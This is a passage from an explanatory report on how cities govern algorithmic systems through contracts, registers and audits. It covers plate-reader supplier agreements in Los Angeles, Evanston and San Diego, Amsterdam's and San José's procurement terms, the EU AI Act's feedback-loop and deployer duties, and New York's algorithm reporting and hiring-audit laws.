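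San Diego's cameras, which share equipment with streetlights under a contract with another company, will stay in place after the vote until the city and Flock agree on their removal. Evanston, Illinois, had even less control over the hardware. It switched off its 19 cameras in August 2025 and gave notice to end the contract, but Flock reinstalled cameras without permission, though it said they were inactive. The last two stayed up until March 2026. A city's authority to end a system is therefore incomplete if the supplier owns the equipment and the contract doesn't say who must remove it and when.

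### What a contract can secure or give away

The agreements in Los Angeles show how much the terms can vary within one police department:

| Supplier | What the agreement secured | What it gave away or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Flock, 2023 | Use of the service for three years | Flock could use recordings and data for any purpose |
| Flock, January 2025 (cameras on loan) | Police ownership of the data | Flock could analyse and anonymise the data; no terms on liability for breaches that Flock caused |
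| Motorola | A yearly audit of the company's data privacy and security, with 30 days' notice; no sharing with federal immigration officers | The audit right covers privacy and security, not the accuracy of alerts |
| Axon | Ownership, security, portability and deletion of data | No specific terms on retention, searches or sharing with other police forces |

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General found no written agreement on how Flock should protect Axon's license plate data, which police searched through Flock's software. Checking the safeguards in each contract separately would not have revealed this gap, because it lay in the connection between the two suppliers.

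Free equipment creates another gap in oversight. Flock lent the city 50 cameras after the January 2025 fires, and the police foundation bought 49 with donations from homeowners' associations. The city attorney's signature line on the loan agreement was still blank. The inspector general therefore recommended that the Police Commission approve every agreement with a plate-reader supplier, even if no money changes hands.

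Some cities have written contract terms for algorithms in general. Amsterdam's standard clauses, published in 2020, require suppliers to provide three kinds of information. "Procedural transparency" covers the choices and assumptions behind the system, "technical transparency" covers what the city or its auditors need to inspect how it works, and "explainability" means the city can explain a result to the person it affects. Separating them helps with the common objection that a system is a trade secret, because an auditor can examine the code in confidence while a resident gets an explanation of her own case.

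San José, California, has suppliers fill in a fact sheet about their system, including its training data, test results and the conditions in which it performs badly. The city shares the template with other governments through the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies it helped to found. An honest answer about those conditions would have been useful to Roseville before it mounted its cameras high up and pointed them at the backs of cars.

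These terms help a city diagnose an error, but it needs more specific terms to break a feedback loop. The housing office would need its supplier to record the reason for each visit, keep old scores and model versions, and hand over all of this in a usable format when the contract ends. It would also need the right to make random checks and to withhold its own findings from retraining. A city that buys only a ranked list loses much of its ability to correct errors, even if the list is accurate at first. An audit clause such as Motorola's is also of little use if nobody in the department has the time or skill to carry out the audit.

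### What the European Union's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is unusual in naming feedback loops. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go into use must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also address any such loop with suitable measures.

The rule covers only systems that "continue to learn." That clearly includes a model that updates itself with each new case. It is less clear whether it includes a model that staff retrain once a year, as Rotterdam did with its welfare model, because each version could count as a fixed product. The words fit the Greens' case even less well, because the formula behind their score never changes.

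The Act divides responsibilities between "providers", who develop a system or have it developed under their own name, and "deployers", who use it. A city that buys software is usually a deployer, but one that builds its own, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, can be both. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it.

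Article 26 sets out most of the deployer's duties. A city must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them;
- suspend the system and inform the provider if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
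- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise;
- tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, with exceptions in law enforcement.

Public bodies must also register their use of most high-risk systems and, under Article 27, assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using one.

The duty to monitor comes closest to what a city needs to find a feedback loop, but six months of logs may not be enough. Restaurant inspections in Chicago can be two years apart, and the differences between patrol methods in Baltimore were still developing after 300 simulated days. A city that keeps only the minimum the Act requires could lack the records it needs to distinguish a change in housing from a change in its own schedule.

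These duties cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Its list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or help decide whether to reduce or reclaim them, so it would probably include a model like Rotterdam's. It also includes some police assessments of individuals and systems that set priorities for emergency services. It does not include software that ranks restaurants or rented buildings for inspection, or forecasts that concern only places. Several of the systems that could most clearly create a feedback loop may therefore fall outside these rules.

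The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July delayed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, which include those of most interest to cities, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as machinery. Nobody has had to comply with Article 15 yet, so there is no evidence of how well it prevents feedback loops.

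### What New York City requires

New York's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they have used that materially affect the public's rights, benefits or safety. Agencies describe each tool's purpose, the data it uses, how staff use the output and whether a supplier was involved. The list includes the child-protection agency's model. The law does not require agencies to test a tool before listing it or to publish how often it is wrong.

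New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires audits of software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's decisions about hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. It doesn't have to establish whether the tool chooses good workers, or whether the tool's earlier choices shaped its training data.

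An inspection model can appear on the city's public list without an audit under either law, and a hiring tool can pass its audit even if it has a feedback loop.

### Do registers and audits change practice?

A public algorithm register tells residents and journalists that a system exists, which they must know before they can ask about it. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020. There is little direct evidence that a register entry has led a city to correct a system. In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Cath and Jansen argue that municipal registers can even distract from whether a city should use a system at all. Amsterdam ended Smart Check because of what it learned in a pilot, not because the public had read a description of it.

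New York's hiring law shows that an audit requirement can depend heavily on enforcement. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it lets each company decide whether its software is covered. Outsiders can't check that decision, so they can't tell how many companies should have published an audit.

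Audits have a better but uneven record. Rotterdam suspended its welfare model in the same year that its audit office criticised it. In Los Angeles, a 2022 police audit found that inactive users' accounts were still open, and an administrator now closes such accounts every working day. But the state auditor had already advised the department in 2020 to add data safeguards to its plate-reader contracts, and the inspector general had to repeat that advice six years later. Changing a contract requires lawyers, money and the supplier's agreement, whereas one employee can close an account in a few minutes. Department policy also called for periodic audits of access to plate data, but the police audit division had produced only the 2022 audit.
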